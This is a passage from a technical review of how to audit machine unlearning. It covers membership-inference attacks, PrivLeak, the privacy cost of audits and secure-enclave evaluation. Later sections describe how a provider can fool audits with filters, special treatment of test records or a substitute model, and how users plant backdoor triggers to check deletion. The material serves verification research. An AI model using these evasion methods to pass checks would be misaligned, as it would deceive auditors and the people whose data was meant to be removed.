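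In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize U-LiRA for using retrained models as its second group, when the model under test has always been through unlearning. Even if that model never saw the record in question, unlearning other records may have changed its answers. Their attack, RULI, instead uses a second group of models that never trained on the record but did unlearn others. Any remaining difference between the groups should come from the record itself.

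The choice of records mattered more than this correction. U-LiRA's developers tested random pictures from one class. Naderloui and colleagues selected vulnerable pictures, those that ordinary LiRA easily detects before unlearning, and unlearned them together with pictures that are hard to detect. The table gives the true positive rate at 1% false positives for SCRUB, an unlearning method from Kurmanji and colleagues; random guessing would give 1%.

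| Pictures tested | U-LiRA | RULI |
|---|---|---|
| Random pictures from one class | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Vulnerable pictures | 8.6% | 11.8% |

An auditor who tested random pictures would have found almost nothing with either attack. A second unlearning method removes small weights and then fine-tunes the model. All four figures for this method were between 0.5% and 1.6%, so neither change revealed a leak.

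Unlearning can also protect two people in the same forget set very differently. When the team unlearned a mixed set with gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning, RULI detected 23% of the vulnerable pictures and none of the well-protected ones at a 1% false positive rate. These figures are rough because each run compares only a few hundred pictures. With 250 unseen pictures, a 1% false positive rate means two or three false alarms.

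### Two shadow models instead of hundreds

*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) proposes A-LiRA, an attack that needs less computation. It trains one shadow model with the record and one without, plus 30 of each kind to set the threshold. To get enough values for the two bell curves, it gives both models 100 copies of the picture, flipped, rotated or shifted. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

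| Attack | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives | Computing time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.706 | 9.7% | 4.8 hours |
| Offline LiRA | 0.663 | 8.6% | 0.2 hours |
| A-LiRA | 0.703 | 10.3% | 0.5 hours |

A-LiRA matches the full attack in about a ninth of the time, but that saving assumes the full attack trains a new set of shadow models for every record. Carlini and colleagues use one set for all records. At the times in the table, a shared set would take less time than A-LiRA once the auditor had about ten records to test. Gu and colleagues report that sharing made the attack less effective in their experiments, so A-LiRA may still be the better choice for a handful of deletion requests.

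The altered copies show how much one model's answers vary between versions of a picture, whereas LiRA measures how much different models' answers to the same picture vary. The accuracy figures suggest that the substitution works for small image classifiers, but an auditor should check it again before using it on other kinds of model.

### Forgetting too strongly also marks a record

The loss on forgotten records, like Alon and Dar's privacy score, can be too high or too low, and either lets an attacker recognise the records.

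Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a set of tests for unlearned language models, measure both failures with a single number:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

The AUC comes from Min-K% Prob, a membership test that scores a text by its least probable words. The test compares the forget set with texts that neither model was trained on. The ideal PrivLeak is zero, and Lee and colleagues accept anything between −5% and 5%. They interpret a large negative value as too little forgetting and a large positive value as too much.

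This reading holds only because *MUSE* calculates the AUC in the opposite direction from usual. A successful membership test normally has an AUC close to 1, but in *MUSE* the original model, which remembers the forget set, has an AUC close to 0. The retrained model's AUC is 0.47. The table shows how the published results on news articles change if an auditor uses the usual direction. The AUCs of the two unlearned models are calculated from their PrivLeak scores.

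| Model | AUC in *MUSE* | PrivLeak in *MUSE* | Usual AUC | PrivLeak with the usual AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | −99.8% | 1.00 | +89% |
| Retrained | 0.47 | 0% | 0.53 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49 | +5.2% | 0.51 | −5% |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.97 | +105.8% | 0.03 | −94% |

With a standard software function for the AUC, a model that has forgotten nothing would score +89%, and an auditor who followed the published rule would conclude that it had forgotten too much. Even the results table in *MUSE* labels a method that scored +109.6% as forgetting too little. The auditor can avoid the confusion by always calculating PrivLeak for the original model too, because the sign of that score is the one that indicates too little forgetting.

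Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested on news articles, only gradient ascent had a PrivLeak score close to zero. But the resulting model scored zero on questions about the retained articles, so it was useless. A provider that reported only PrivLeak could present this model as its best result.

PrivLeak is still in use. *GROM* (2026) reports it as a percentage and *EvoMU* (2026) as a fraction. *EvoMU* also warns that Min-K% Prob can vary widely with the sample of texts. A small difference between two scores may therefore be due to chance.

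Because PrivLeak is based on an average, opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose that after unlearning, half of the forget set has a lower loss than any unseen text and the other half has a higher loss than any unseen text. An attacker could recognise every forgotten record, but the AUC would be 0.5. If the retrained model's AUC were also 0.5, PrivLeak would be zero, the ideal score. U-LiRA and RULI can detect both kinds of error because they learn from examples how unlearned records look. Offline LiRA flags only unusually high confidence, so it misses records that the model has forgotten too strongly.

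### Swapping the forgotten and unseen records

PrivLeak uses the retrained model's score to correct for differences between the forget set and the unseen texts. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) argues that this kind of correction can still give misleading results, and proposes the unlearning sample inference game instead. In this game, an attacker receives records from either the forget set or a test set that the model never saw, and guesses which set they came from. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "forgotten" for records from the forget set and for records from the test set, averaged over all ways of dividing the data.

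Nobody can try every division, so the practical version, the SWAP test, uses two. The auditor takes two sets of equal size, A and B. In the first run, the model trains on A and unlearns it, and B remains unseen. In the second run, A and B change places. Suppose the attacker tends to say "forgotten" about A because its texts are simpler:

| | Says "forgotten" about A | Says "forgotten" about B | Difference, forgotten minus unseen |
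|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, A forgotten | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Retraining, B forgotten | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Approximate method, A forgotten | 80% | 40% | +40 points |
| Approximate method, B forgotten | 70% | 50% | −20 points |

The average is zero for retraining, because a model trained on neither set cannot depend on which one the auditor calls forgotten. It is 10 points for the approximate method. The paper proves that no attacker has any advantage against retraining in this test, and shows that this guarantee does not hold for two randomly chosen, overlapping divisions.

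The auditor only needs permission to run the provider's procedure twice, not a retrained model. But the advantage is another average, so it can still be low when a small number of people are exposed.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

A successful attack can contradict a provider's claim of (ε,δ)-indistinguishability. If the attack flags a share TPR of the unlearned models' forgotten records, and a share FPR of the same kind of records under the reference procedure, the definition requires

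TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With a true positive rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 1% and δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If these rates were exact, a provider that declared ε = 1 would have made a false claim.

They are only estimates, however. Suppose the auditor tested 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 unseen records, and flagged 100 of the forgotten ones and 10 of the unseen ones. Allowing for sampling error with 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%, so the bound falls to about 1.5. With 100 records of each kind, flagging 10 and 1 would give the same rates, but the uncertainty would be too large to establish any bound above zero.

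This calculation also assumes that the results are independent. Results from records tested on the same model are not, because a single unusual training run can affect all of them. The auditor has to fix the threshold before looking at the results, because trying many thresholds and reporting the best one would make the bound too high.

The guarantee also limits how often any attacker can guess correctly between two equally likely cases. *Attribute-to-Delete* puts this limit at ½e^ε + δ, which passes 100% at an ε of about 0.7 and rules out nothing beyond that. When δ is zero, the definition gives a tighter limit of e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 95% for ε = 3.

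### Guessing which half the model unlearned

An auditor who can run the provider's procedure can get stronger evidence by guessing about many records together. In the July 2026 audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the model in each run trained on a fixed retain set and a random half of a pool of data batches, then unlearned that half. The team made its guesses as follows:

1. They scored every batch in the pool with a method based on LiRA, using separate runs to learn how chosen and unchosen batches look after unlearning.
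2. They guessed that the batches with the highest scores had been in the training data and that those with the lowest scores had not. They made no guess about the rest.
3. They counted the correct guesses, which they call the overlap score. By chance, half of the guesses would be right.

The average overlap score then gives a lower bound on ε. The smallest possible pool has two batches, and the model trains on one and then unlearns it. If the unlearning method meets its ε guarantee, both possible models are within ε of a model retrained without either batch. They are therefore within 2ε of each other, and the auditor can guess which batch was used with a probability of at most e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)) of being right. If 90% of the guesses are right, e^(2ε) must be at least 9, and ε at least 1.1, before allowing for sampling error.

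The pool was either 4,500 pictures from CIFAR-100, a public image collection, or the lines of 33 Shakespeare characters. The table shows the 95% confidence lower bounds for three methods when the pictures were divided at random.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Correction based on the curvature of the loss | 142.5 | 4.2 |

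All the bounds above 50 come from the image data. On Shakespeare, no heuristic method had a bound above about 16, and this auditor could detect almost nothing after gradient ascent. The curvature method had the highest bound of all. Its formal certificate assumes a bowl-shaped loss, so it does not cover this neural network.

The guarantee covers the whole forget set, and small traces add up, so a bound of 81.5 does not mean that each person in the set is badly exposed. Each run on the pictures unlearned about 2,250 of them. If every picture contributed equally, 81.5 would correspond to an ε of only about 0.04 per picture, which would expose hardly anyone. But a few pictures could account for much of the total, so the auditor needs a separate test of individual records to find out who is at risk.

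The low bounds for certified methods are also hard to interpret. One of these methods limits the size of the weights and adds noise during unlearning. Its bound was about zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues loosened the guarantee to ε = 100,000. Either the method protects records far better than its guarantee requires, or the attack was too weak to find the traces.

The contrast between "near zero" and "above 50" comes partly from the design of the test. For this method, the pool had only six batches of 750 pictures each, so there were only 20 ways to choose half of them. By the paper's formula, even an auditor who guessed the right half in all 100 runs could not have reported a bound above about 3.2. The heuristic methods were tested with 4,500 single-picture batches, which allowed much higher bounds.

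Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the auditor for weakness on simple problems that meet the bowl-shape assumption. For one method with a guarantee of ε = 10, the auditor's best bound was about 2.5. So the true ε can be several times the measured one, even under favourable conditions.

### Does unlearning expose the people who stay?

A membership audit normally tests the records that the provider removed. Gu and colleagues also tested the retained ones. Earlier research had found a "privacy onion effect", in which removing some records can expose people whose records remain, because a person is harder to single out when other records resemble theirs. This matters most if the provider trained the original model with differential privacy and promised everyone in the data a certain ε.

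The team trained image classifiers with differential privacy, at ε = 2 or ε = 6, and then applied three unlearning methods. In these models, all the unlearned records became safer. But at ε = 2, each method pushed some retained records over the privacy limit, and it pushed more over when the removed records had been the most exposed. This effect appeared weaker at ε = 6, the looser guarantee. In models trained without differential privacy, a small share of the unlearned records became easier to detect.

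It is uncertain how many retained records actually exceeded the limit. The paper correctly explains that the logarithm of TPR/FPR should stay below ε, but its formal criteria compare the ratio itself with ε. A guarantee of ε = 2 allows a ratio of up to e², or about 7.4, so a record with a ratio of 3 would fail the formal criterion without violating the guarantee.

Chance alone can also produce a high ratio. For each record, the team took the highest ratio from about 250 models trained on it and 250 not trained on it. Even if the record left no trace, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that at least three of the models trained on it scored above all the others. Setting the threshold to allow one false positive would then give a ratio of 3 or more.

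An auditor can check for such errors by training a model from scratch on the retain set with the same differentially private method. The original guarantee holds for that model too, so any violations the test finds in it are probably mistakes. Finding more violations in the unlearned model than in the retrained one is evidence that unlearning exposed people whose data was retained.

### When an attack finds nothing

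If a membership test cannot distinguish forgotten records from unseen ones, the information may be gone, or the test may be too weak. The same test should at least detect the records in the original model.

Sun and colleagues argue that passing this check is not enough, because unlearned records may resemble neither the training records nor the unseen ones. They prove an upper limit on the test's error, and this limit rises with the mismatch. A higher limit means that more error is possible, but it doesn't measure how much occurs in a given audit.

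The estimated share of removed records that look unseen can vary widely with the test. The SMI paper compared tests on image classifiers retrained without 5% of the data, so every removed record was absent and the correct share was 100%. On one network trained on CIFAR-100, a test that compares outputs before and after unlearning put the share at 10%, LiRA at 87%, and the better version of SMI, the paper's own method, at 93%.

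This comparison favours methods that tend to label records "forgotten", since a test that gave every record that label would have scored 100%. To show that SMI also detects records that remain, the team would need to test it on models that retain a known share of the records. The team also applied SMI to approximate methods. On a smaller network, SMI rated 76% of the records as forgotten after SCRUB, 63% after fine-tuning and 90% after retraining, but the correct figures for SCRUB and fine-tuning are unknown.

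SMI also needs about 20 records per class, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker than membership tests for single records. It can help an auditor judge a large deletion, but not whether one customer's photograph is still detectable. An attack such as U-LiRA or RULI is more suitable for a single photograph because its shadow models have unlearned the record.

### Planted text in fine-tuned language models

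Most of these results come from image classifiers. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* notes that training enough language models to measure true positives at a low false positive rate is often impractical. Published audits of fine-tuned language models are much rarer than unlearning studies on images, and the audits that use shadow models are small.

Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two old models, GPT-2 small and the 70-million-weight Pythia, on 15,000 text records. They also trained the models on 1,000 seven-token sequences, then applied unlearning to some of these. Using 60 shadow models, the RULI attack detected up to 54% of the unlearned sequences at a 1% false positive rate. A separate test distinguished unlearned from retrained models with an AUC of about 0.95. Short memorised texts can therefore remain easy to detect after unlearning, but this is weak evidence about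 models thousands of times larger.

Canaries make larger audits practical because the auditor can measure the false positive rate on canaries left out of training, without shadow models. The 3,000 canaries that Mitchell and colleagues left out are enough to measure fairly low rates. A 1% rate would mean 30 false alarms, and 0.1% would mean three.

Extracting a planted secret can give a much stronger bound. If the four-digit codes in Schwarzschild and colleagues' canaries are random, a model that never trained on a canary ranks its code first with a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000. The auditor therefore knows the false positive rate without measuring it. Suppose a fine-tuned model ranks the right code first for 50 of 100 canaries. Then

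ε ≥ ln(0.5 / 0.0001) ≈ 8.5

Sampling error lowers this only to about 8.3 if the canaries are independent. In the earlier example, a membership test with 100 records of each kind could not establish any bound. But if the provider planted each canary 16 times, the bound applies to the 16 copies together.

The same calculation works after unlearning. Suppose the model now ranks the right code first for only 2 of the 100 canaries. That is still 200 times the number expected by chance, and ε is at least 5.3, or about 3.6 after allowing for sampling error, even though the provider could report that it removed 96% of the leak. The auditor should then check whether the model writes these codes in its replies, since a code can rank first among the 10,000 even when the model is more likely to write something else.

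## Does the audit itself reveal private data?

An auditor checks whether a hospital's model has unlearned one patient's records by asking it questions whose answers depend on those records. Similar records from other patients also affect the answers, so the auditor may learn whether those patients are in the training data too. Those patients didn't request deletion and weren't asked to consent to the audit.

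### Two games played with the same queries

*Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) describes this problem as two games. In the compliance game, the provider has applied either the full unlearning update or only a share η of it, and the auditor has to tell which. In the curiosity game, the same auditor uses the same answers to guess whether a particular retained record was in the training data. The auditor follows the agreed procedure but may draw extra conclusions from the results.

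Three numbers describe how well the auditor does:

- α is the probability of passing a provider that did only part of the work.
- α′ is the probability of failing a provider that did all of it.
- β is the auditor's advantage in the curiosity game. It is the probability of guessing "in the training data" when the record was there, minus the probability of guessing this when it was not. Zero means the answers are no help, and 1 means certainty.

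The main result is that, apart from terms that vanish for large datasets,

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

A more accurate audit therefore reveals more about the retained record. The number κ measures how closely the two games are linked for that record:

κ = |ρ| / (1 − η) × (pull of the retained record / combined pull of the forget set)

A record's pull is the size of its effect on the model's weights, adjusted for the curvature of the loss. The number ρ compares the directions of the two records' effects. It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite ways, and 0 if they are perpendicular. The most exposed people are therefore those whose records affect the model strongly and in much the same way as the deleted ones.

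If both error rates are 5% and κ is 0.2, the auditor's advantage is at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the record was equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the auditor guesses correctly at least 59% of the time.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the value for the worst-placed record was roughly 0.2 when the forget set made up no more than a tenth of the data and the provider had done no unlearning. A provider that did most of the unlearning is harder to catch, so the auditor needs more precise answers, which reveal more about everyone else. The table applies the formula to the same record, with both error rates kept at 5%.

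| Share of the unlearning done | κ | Minimum advantage | Correct guesses about the retained record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.18 | 59% |
| Half | 0.4 | 0.36 | 68% |
| Four fifths | 1.0 | 0.90 | 95% |

Most retained records had a κ close to zero, and only a few were badly exposed. κ is inversely proportional to the square root of the forget set's size, so quadrupling the forget set halves κ. Deletion requests from single customers are therefore the hardest to audit without exposing somebody else.

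### How far does the proof reach?

The proof covers models with a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, such as logistic regression, but not deep neural networks. The value of 0.2 comes from logistic regression on artificial points in two dimensions, so it may be very different for a commercial model.

The proof also assumes that the auditor knows the forget set and chooses the queries without knowing the retained record. An auditor who knew every retained record could look for queries that those records do not affect, but would already have the private data that the audit might reveal. The provider also knows the retained records, but an auditor who suspects it of cheating cannot safely let it choose the queries.

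The terms left out of the simple formula are a more serious problem. They shrink as the training set grows, but so does the effect of any single record. With the constants given in the proof, the omitted terms are always larger than the main term, so the full inequality gives only a negative lower bound on β. The simple formula is better justified for queries that respond only to the direction in which the forget set shifts the model, because the largest omitted term then disappears. In the logistic regression experiments, the measured leak was consistently higher than the simple formula predicts. The figures in the table are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

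The advantage β also includes whatever an ordinary user could learn from the same queries. An audit adds little to the risk if the provider already sells access to the model's probabilities, but more if the auditor gets probabilities that customers never see.

### What happens in neural networks?

Tang and colleagues also tested neural networks, training 128 on Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records, and 32 on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures. Each network trained on the forget set and a random half of the remaining data. They then unlearned 1,000 shopping records or 500 pictures. To imitate a dishonest provider, they stopped the unlearning after a fraction of the planned passes through the data.

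The auditor put up to 30 randomly chosen queries to the models, and got better at both games with more queries. Ten queries were enough to recognise a provider that had done only a tenth of the work. At the same level of compliance error, SalUn leaked more about the retained record than gradient ascent. Leakage was also higher when all the forgotten pictures came from one class. This fits the formula, since pictures from the same class tend to pull the model in similar directions.

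These results show that the tension exists in neural networks, but do not confirm the formula there. The team did not calculate κ for the networks, and each test followed a single retained record. More queries would also improve both kinds of guess even if the two were unrelated, because every answer carries some information about the model. The experiment used random queries. To show that the trade-off is unavoidable, someone would have to search for queries that detect incomplete unlearning without exposing retained records, and fail to find any.

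### Would planted records avoid the trade-off?

If an auditor runs the provider's whole procedure on public or invented data, the resulting model contains no customer data that the audit could expose. The trade-off matters when the auditor queries the delivered model, which was trained on real people's records.

Canaries may help here, though this is an inference from the formula, since Tang and colleagues did not test planted records. A forget set of random character strings probably pulls the model in a direction that has little to do with customers' emails, so ρ and κ would both be close to zero. If ρ were a tenth of its value in the first example, κ would be 0.02 and the minimum advantage would fall from 0.18 to 0.018. Planting many canaries should reduce the advantage further, because κ falls as the forget set grows.

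Canaries that don't resemble the customers' records are weaker evidence about real deletions, but realistic canaries change the model in directions closer to those of the records. A low κ doesn't prove that the audit is safe, because the formula gives only a minimum for the leak.

A reasonable compromise is to use many unusual canaries to check that the provider ran the deletion at all, and fewer realistic ones to check how well it worked. The auditor can then reserve the most revealing queries for the realistic canaries.

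### Evidence that only the provider can see

Tiwary and colleagues try to escape the conflict by separating what the provider measures from what outsiders see. They propose auditability, which the provider computes from the log-probability gap between the original and unlearned models, as a fourth measure of unlearning. Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap, so the researchers add a further training stage called GapWiden. It minimises

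max(0, 6 − average gap on a forgotten answer) + a penalty for any gap on retained answers

The first term reaches zero when the average gap is 6, which means the words of the forgotten answer have become about 400 times less likely on average. This raised auditability from 0.62 to 1.00, the maximum, in a model with 8 billion weights that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors by gradient ascent.

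The wider gap also made the forgotten records easier for outsiders to recognise. Tiwary and colleagues measured this leak as the distance of an attacker's AUC from 0.5, so the highest possible value is 0.5. After gradient ascent it was 0.10, and GapWiden raised it to 0.30. A second stage, GapVeil, is meant to hide the signal when users query the model:

1. The original model, from before the unlearning, drafts an answer.
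2. The provider calculates the gap between the two models for that draft. If the gap is below a threshold, the user receives the draft.
3. Otherwise, the original model drafts again without the content words of the rejected drafts. It gets up to three more attempts.
4. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

With GapVeil, the leak was between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven unlearning methods. This is a large improvement for the methods that had leaked most, but not for gradient ascent, which had started at 0.10. The paper's main results nevertheless show almost perfect protection, probably because the leakage score counts any AUC below 0.5 as perfect protection. But an attacker can reverse the guesses, as the researchers note elsewhere in the paper.

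#### Can an auditor trust the gap?

The provider holds both models and calculates the gap, so an auditor who distrusts the provider has no independent evidence. As in other kinds of audit, the provider could forge the evidence, here by submitting figures from a model that it never uses. GapWiden further weakens the measure because it trains the model on the same quantity that the provider later reports. An auditability of 1.00 then shows that this training worked, but the model may have become less likely to produce the facts in their original wording and no less likely to produce them in other words.

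The choice of statistic can also make a provider's unlearning look more successful than it was. For each method, Tiwary and colleagues report the best of four ways to calculate the gap. For gradient difference, three gave a perfect score of 1.0 and the fourth gave 0.0. An auditor should choose the statistic in advance and test it on new wordings of the forgotten facts.

An auditor could insist on calculating the gap personally, but this creates another privacy risk, because anyone who can compare the two models can use a large gap to recognise the deleted records. The researchers warn that someone who obtained the weights of either model might be able to extract the data, and that using the method on models with public weights would carry severe risks.

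#### Has the provider deleted anything?

Under GapVeil, the model trained on the deleted records still writes every answer, and the unlearned model only helps decide which drafts to reject. This suppresses the records' influence rather than removing it, and it contradicts any claim that the provider has stopped using a model trained on the records.

It also explains much of the improvement in retention. After gradient ascent, the 8-billion-weight model scored 0.28 on questions about retained authors. With GapVeil the score was 0.97, but the original model was answering in place of the damaged one, which had not recovered.

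The published examples show that answers can still reveal supposedly forgotten facts. When asked whether an invented nutrition writer's books are used for educational purposes, the original model replied that several academic courses use them. With GapVeil, the answer was that institutions around the world use them as textbook material. The paper's forgetting score would largely miss this restatement of the same fact, because it counts how many of the correct answer's content words reappear. In another example, the system denied that an invented geologist taught anywhere, although the original answer named her university. If she were a real customer, the provider would have replaced a disclosure with a false statement about her.

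Auditability is still useful inside a company, for example to check that a deletion request was processed and did not affect other records. For an outside auditor, it is at most a reason to run further tests.

### Adding noise and limiting queries

Tang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the model's answers does not improve the trade-off between protecting retained records and auditing accurately. Noise makes both games harder, and the auditor can compensate with more queries. If the provider doubles the noise, the auditor needs four times as many queries to restore the original precision. Limiting the number of queries also reduces the leak only by making the audit less accurate. The provider and auditor should therefore agree on the noise and the number of queries together.

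Differential privacy during training gives stronger protection but limits the audit. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no test can have an advantage above about 0.05 on a single record. If κ is 0.2, the simple formula then requires α and α′ to add up to at least 75%, compared with 100% for guessing. This limit matters less than it seems, because such a model also holds very little information about any one deleted record. The unlearning step must also preserve the privacy guarantee, and Gu and colleagues found that it may not.

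### Reporting only totals

A trusted service could run the test and publish only totals with some noise, instead of passing every answer to the auditor. *Access Denied* (2025) studied this for tables that count a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, and found that the results remained reliable with ε = 0.5 for a sample of 1,000 records and with ε = 0.05 for samples of more than 5,000.

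Small deletion requests are harder to protect this way. At ε = 0.5, the noise usually added to a single count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 records. That is 0.3 percentage points for a forget set of 1,000 records, but 7 points for a set of 40.

The noise normally hides whether one person's record is in the test data. It does not guarantee the same protection for someone whose record was retained in the training data, because that record can shift the model's answers to many test questions at once. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals less, but a retained record that strongly affects the test could still change the result when it is close.

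A provider may also exploit the noise. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an auditor who divides a fixed privacy budget among several statistics, with a larger share making a statistic more precise. The provider knows the division and puts its effort where problems are most visible. In a calculated example with three kinds of harm, the auditor gave the most important one 80% of the privacy budget and 60% of the capacity for follow-up investigations. Compared with an equal division, the provider roughly doubled its effort on that harm and cut its effort on each of the others by more than 70%. In an unlearning audit, a provider might concentrate on forgetting in English if it knew that the Hindi results would be too noisy to reveal poor forgetting in Hindi.

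Burnat and Davidson also require a regulator or trusted service to add the noise, or at least verify it. A provider that controlled the release could return the same number whatever the data, which would protect everyone's privacy perfectly but give the auditor no information.

### Running the audit in a sealed computer

A secure enclave can play the part of the trusted service. It is a protected environment on a computer chip, and even the company that owns the computer should not be able to read what is inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one for an evaluation in which neither side saw the other's secrets:

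1. One party rents a machine with an enclave, which encrypts everything in its memory.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software that it is running. Both parties check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The provider sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test prompts, both encrypted. Code runs only if both parties approve it.
4. The evaluator receives total scores, and the enclave shuts down.

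The team tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry group, and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the main benefit as keeping test questions out of future training data.

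In an unlearning audit, the same arrangement could let the auditor's code use the real forget set without the auditor's staff reading it. The code could also calculate the gap between the original and unlearned models, so the auditor would not have to rely on the provider's figures. The pilot tested safety, not unlearning, and did not try this.

Both parties still have to trust somebody, and Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the chip maker will not work together to break the protection. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the secrecy of the evaluators' prompts depended heavily on the chip makers. An enclave protects the inputs but does not limit what the results reveal. If the agreed code releases a probability for every query, the auditor can play the curiosity game as before. The two sides therefore have to agree on which totals the code will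 release, and on any noise it will add, before they approve it.

Even a perfect enclave shows only which model the auditor tested, and the provider could serve its customers a different one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that users also receive signed evidence that each response came from the audited model, and that the system keep no trace of earlier prompts. With GapVeil, that evidence would also have to cover the original model, because the original model generates the answers.

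## Can a provider pass the tests without doing the work?

Most auditors have no secure enclave and see only the answers that the provider sends them. The provider may have reason to cheat because retraining is expensive and deleting useful records can make the model worse. The table lists four general ways a declaration can be false while the answers look right.

| What the provider does | Why the answers look right | What could expose it |
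|---|---|---|
| Carries out only part of the update | The update changed the answers that the auditor checks | More precise tests, new wordings, further training |
| Puts a filter in front of an unchanged model | The filter stops the forgotten answers | Access to the weights or internal activity |
| Recognises the test records and treats them specially | Only the tested records seem forgotten | Probes that the provider has never seen |
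| Shows the auditor a different model | The model under test really did unlearn | Comparing it with the model that customers use |

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, measured how often such deceptions succeed. They built one for requests to delete a whole class of pictures and another for requests to delete individual pictures. Both left the model's internal processing of the pictures unchanged, but they passed tests of only the model's outputs in 97.0% and 97.7% of cases on average, respectively.

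### Athena: secret triggers planted by users

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Athena*, proposed an early test that users can run without the provider's help:

1. Before handing over their data, a user adds a secret trigger to some of it, such as four changed pixels, and gives all the altered records the same wrong label.
2. After training, the user checks that the trigger works, meaning that the model gives the wrong label to new pictures with the trigger.
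3. The user asks the provider to delete the data.
4. The user sends more pictures with the trigger and counts the wrong labels. If the trigger still works, the provider probably kept the data in the model.

Customers can use triggers in a similar way to verify fine-tuning, except that there the trigger is supposed to work.

The test depends on two probabilities. Let p be the chance that a picture with the trigger gets the wrong label if the provider kept the data, and q the chance if it deleted the data. The user can estimate p before requesting deletion, and q by trying a new trigger that the model has never seen. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, and the user accuses the provider if at least half of the pictures get the wrong label. With five queries, that means three or more:

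chance of accusing an honest provider = the sum, for k from 3 to 5, of C(5, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.9%

chance of missing a dishonest one = the sum, for k from 0 to 2, of C(5, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 5.8%

Both errors fall quickly as the user sends more queries.

| Queries | Honest provider accused | Dishonest provider missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.0007% | 0.06% |

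In an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which participating users altered half of their pictures, p was about 96% and q about 8%. With 30 queries and false accusations limited to 0.1%, the formula gives a chance of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ of missing a dishonest provider. This is far too optimistic for an individual user, because the formula uses average rates and some users' triggers work much better than others. Sommer and colleagues also calculated this chance with these differences included. The table shows their results for users who test alone and for users who pool their results, with 30 queries each.

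| Data | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 2.1% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |
| Pictures (CIFAR-10) | 3.8% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| News articles (AG News) | 8.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |

Pooling also protects honest providers. Some users' triggers seemed to work on models that had never trained on those users' data, probably because another user had chosen a similar trigger and the same label.

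The trigger makes the test much stronger than ordinary membership inference, which missed a dishonest provider 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the same number of queries and the same limit on false accusations. But users have to alter a few dozen records before training, so they can't test the deletion of data a company already holds. They also have to query the model anonymously, because a provider that knew who was asking could answer that user differently.

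A provider can also search for the altered records. Three standard defences reduced p to between 59% and 76% on CIFAR-10, which was still high enough for a test with 30 queries. In a simulation where the provider removed 70% of the altered records, p fell to 25% and the test missed about 80% of dishonest providers. A user who had measured p beforehand would at least know that the trigger was too weak for a reliable test.

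### Passing the test while keeping the information

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a provider can keep information from the deleted data and still pass both trigger tests and a check in which the auditor repeats every step of the retraining. In the paper's main method, the provider retrains without the deleted records but chooses retained records that move the weights in much the same way as the deleted ones would. The auditor finds that every step is reproducible and uses only permitted data.

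How much a customer loses from this depends on how closely other records can match the deleted one. Other records can easily match an ordinary photograph of a cat, but probably not a phone number that appears nowhere else. The result most undermines the claim that the deleted data had no influence, since the provider used that data to decide what the model would train on.

Researchers have since tried to make behavioural tests harder to anticipate. In *Really Unlearned?* (2024), the user asks for the deletion of one set of records and then tests a different record, whose prediction depends on that set. The deletion request therefore doesn't reveal to the provider which record the user will check. Users still have to prepare the records before training.

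Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TruVRF*, avoid planted records altogether. Their auditor receives copies of the model from before and after the unlearning and measures its sensitivity to chosen data, which reflects how strongly that data would change the weights in further training. TruVRF looks for three kinds of dishonest provider:

- A neglecting provider ignores the request, so the sensitivity hardly changes.
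- A lazy provider deletes only some of the records, so the sensitivity changes less than it should. To estimate how many records are gone, the auditor trains several models on different amounts of the data and compares the changes.
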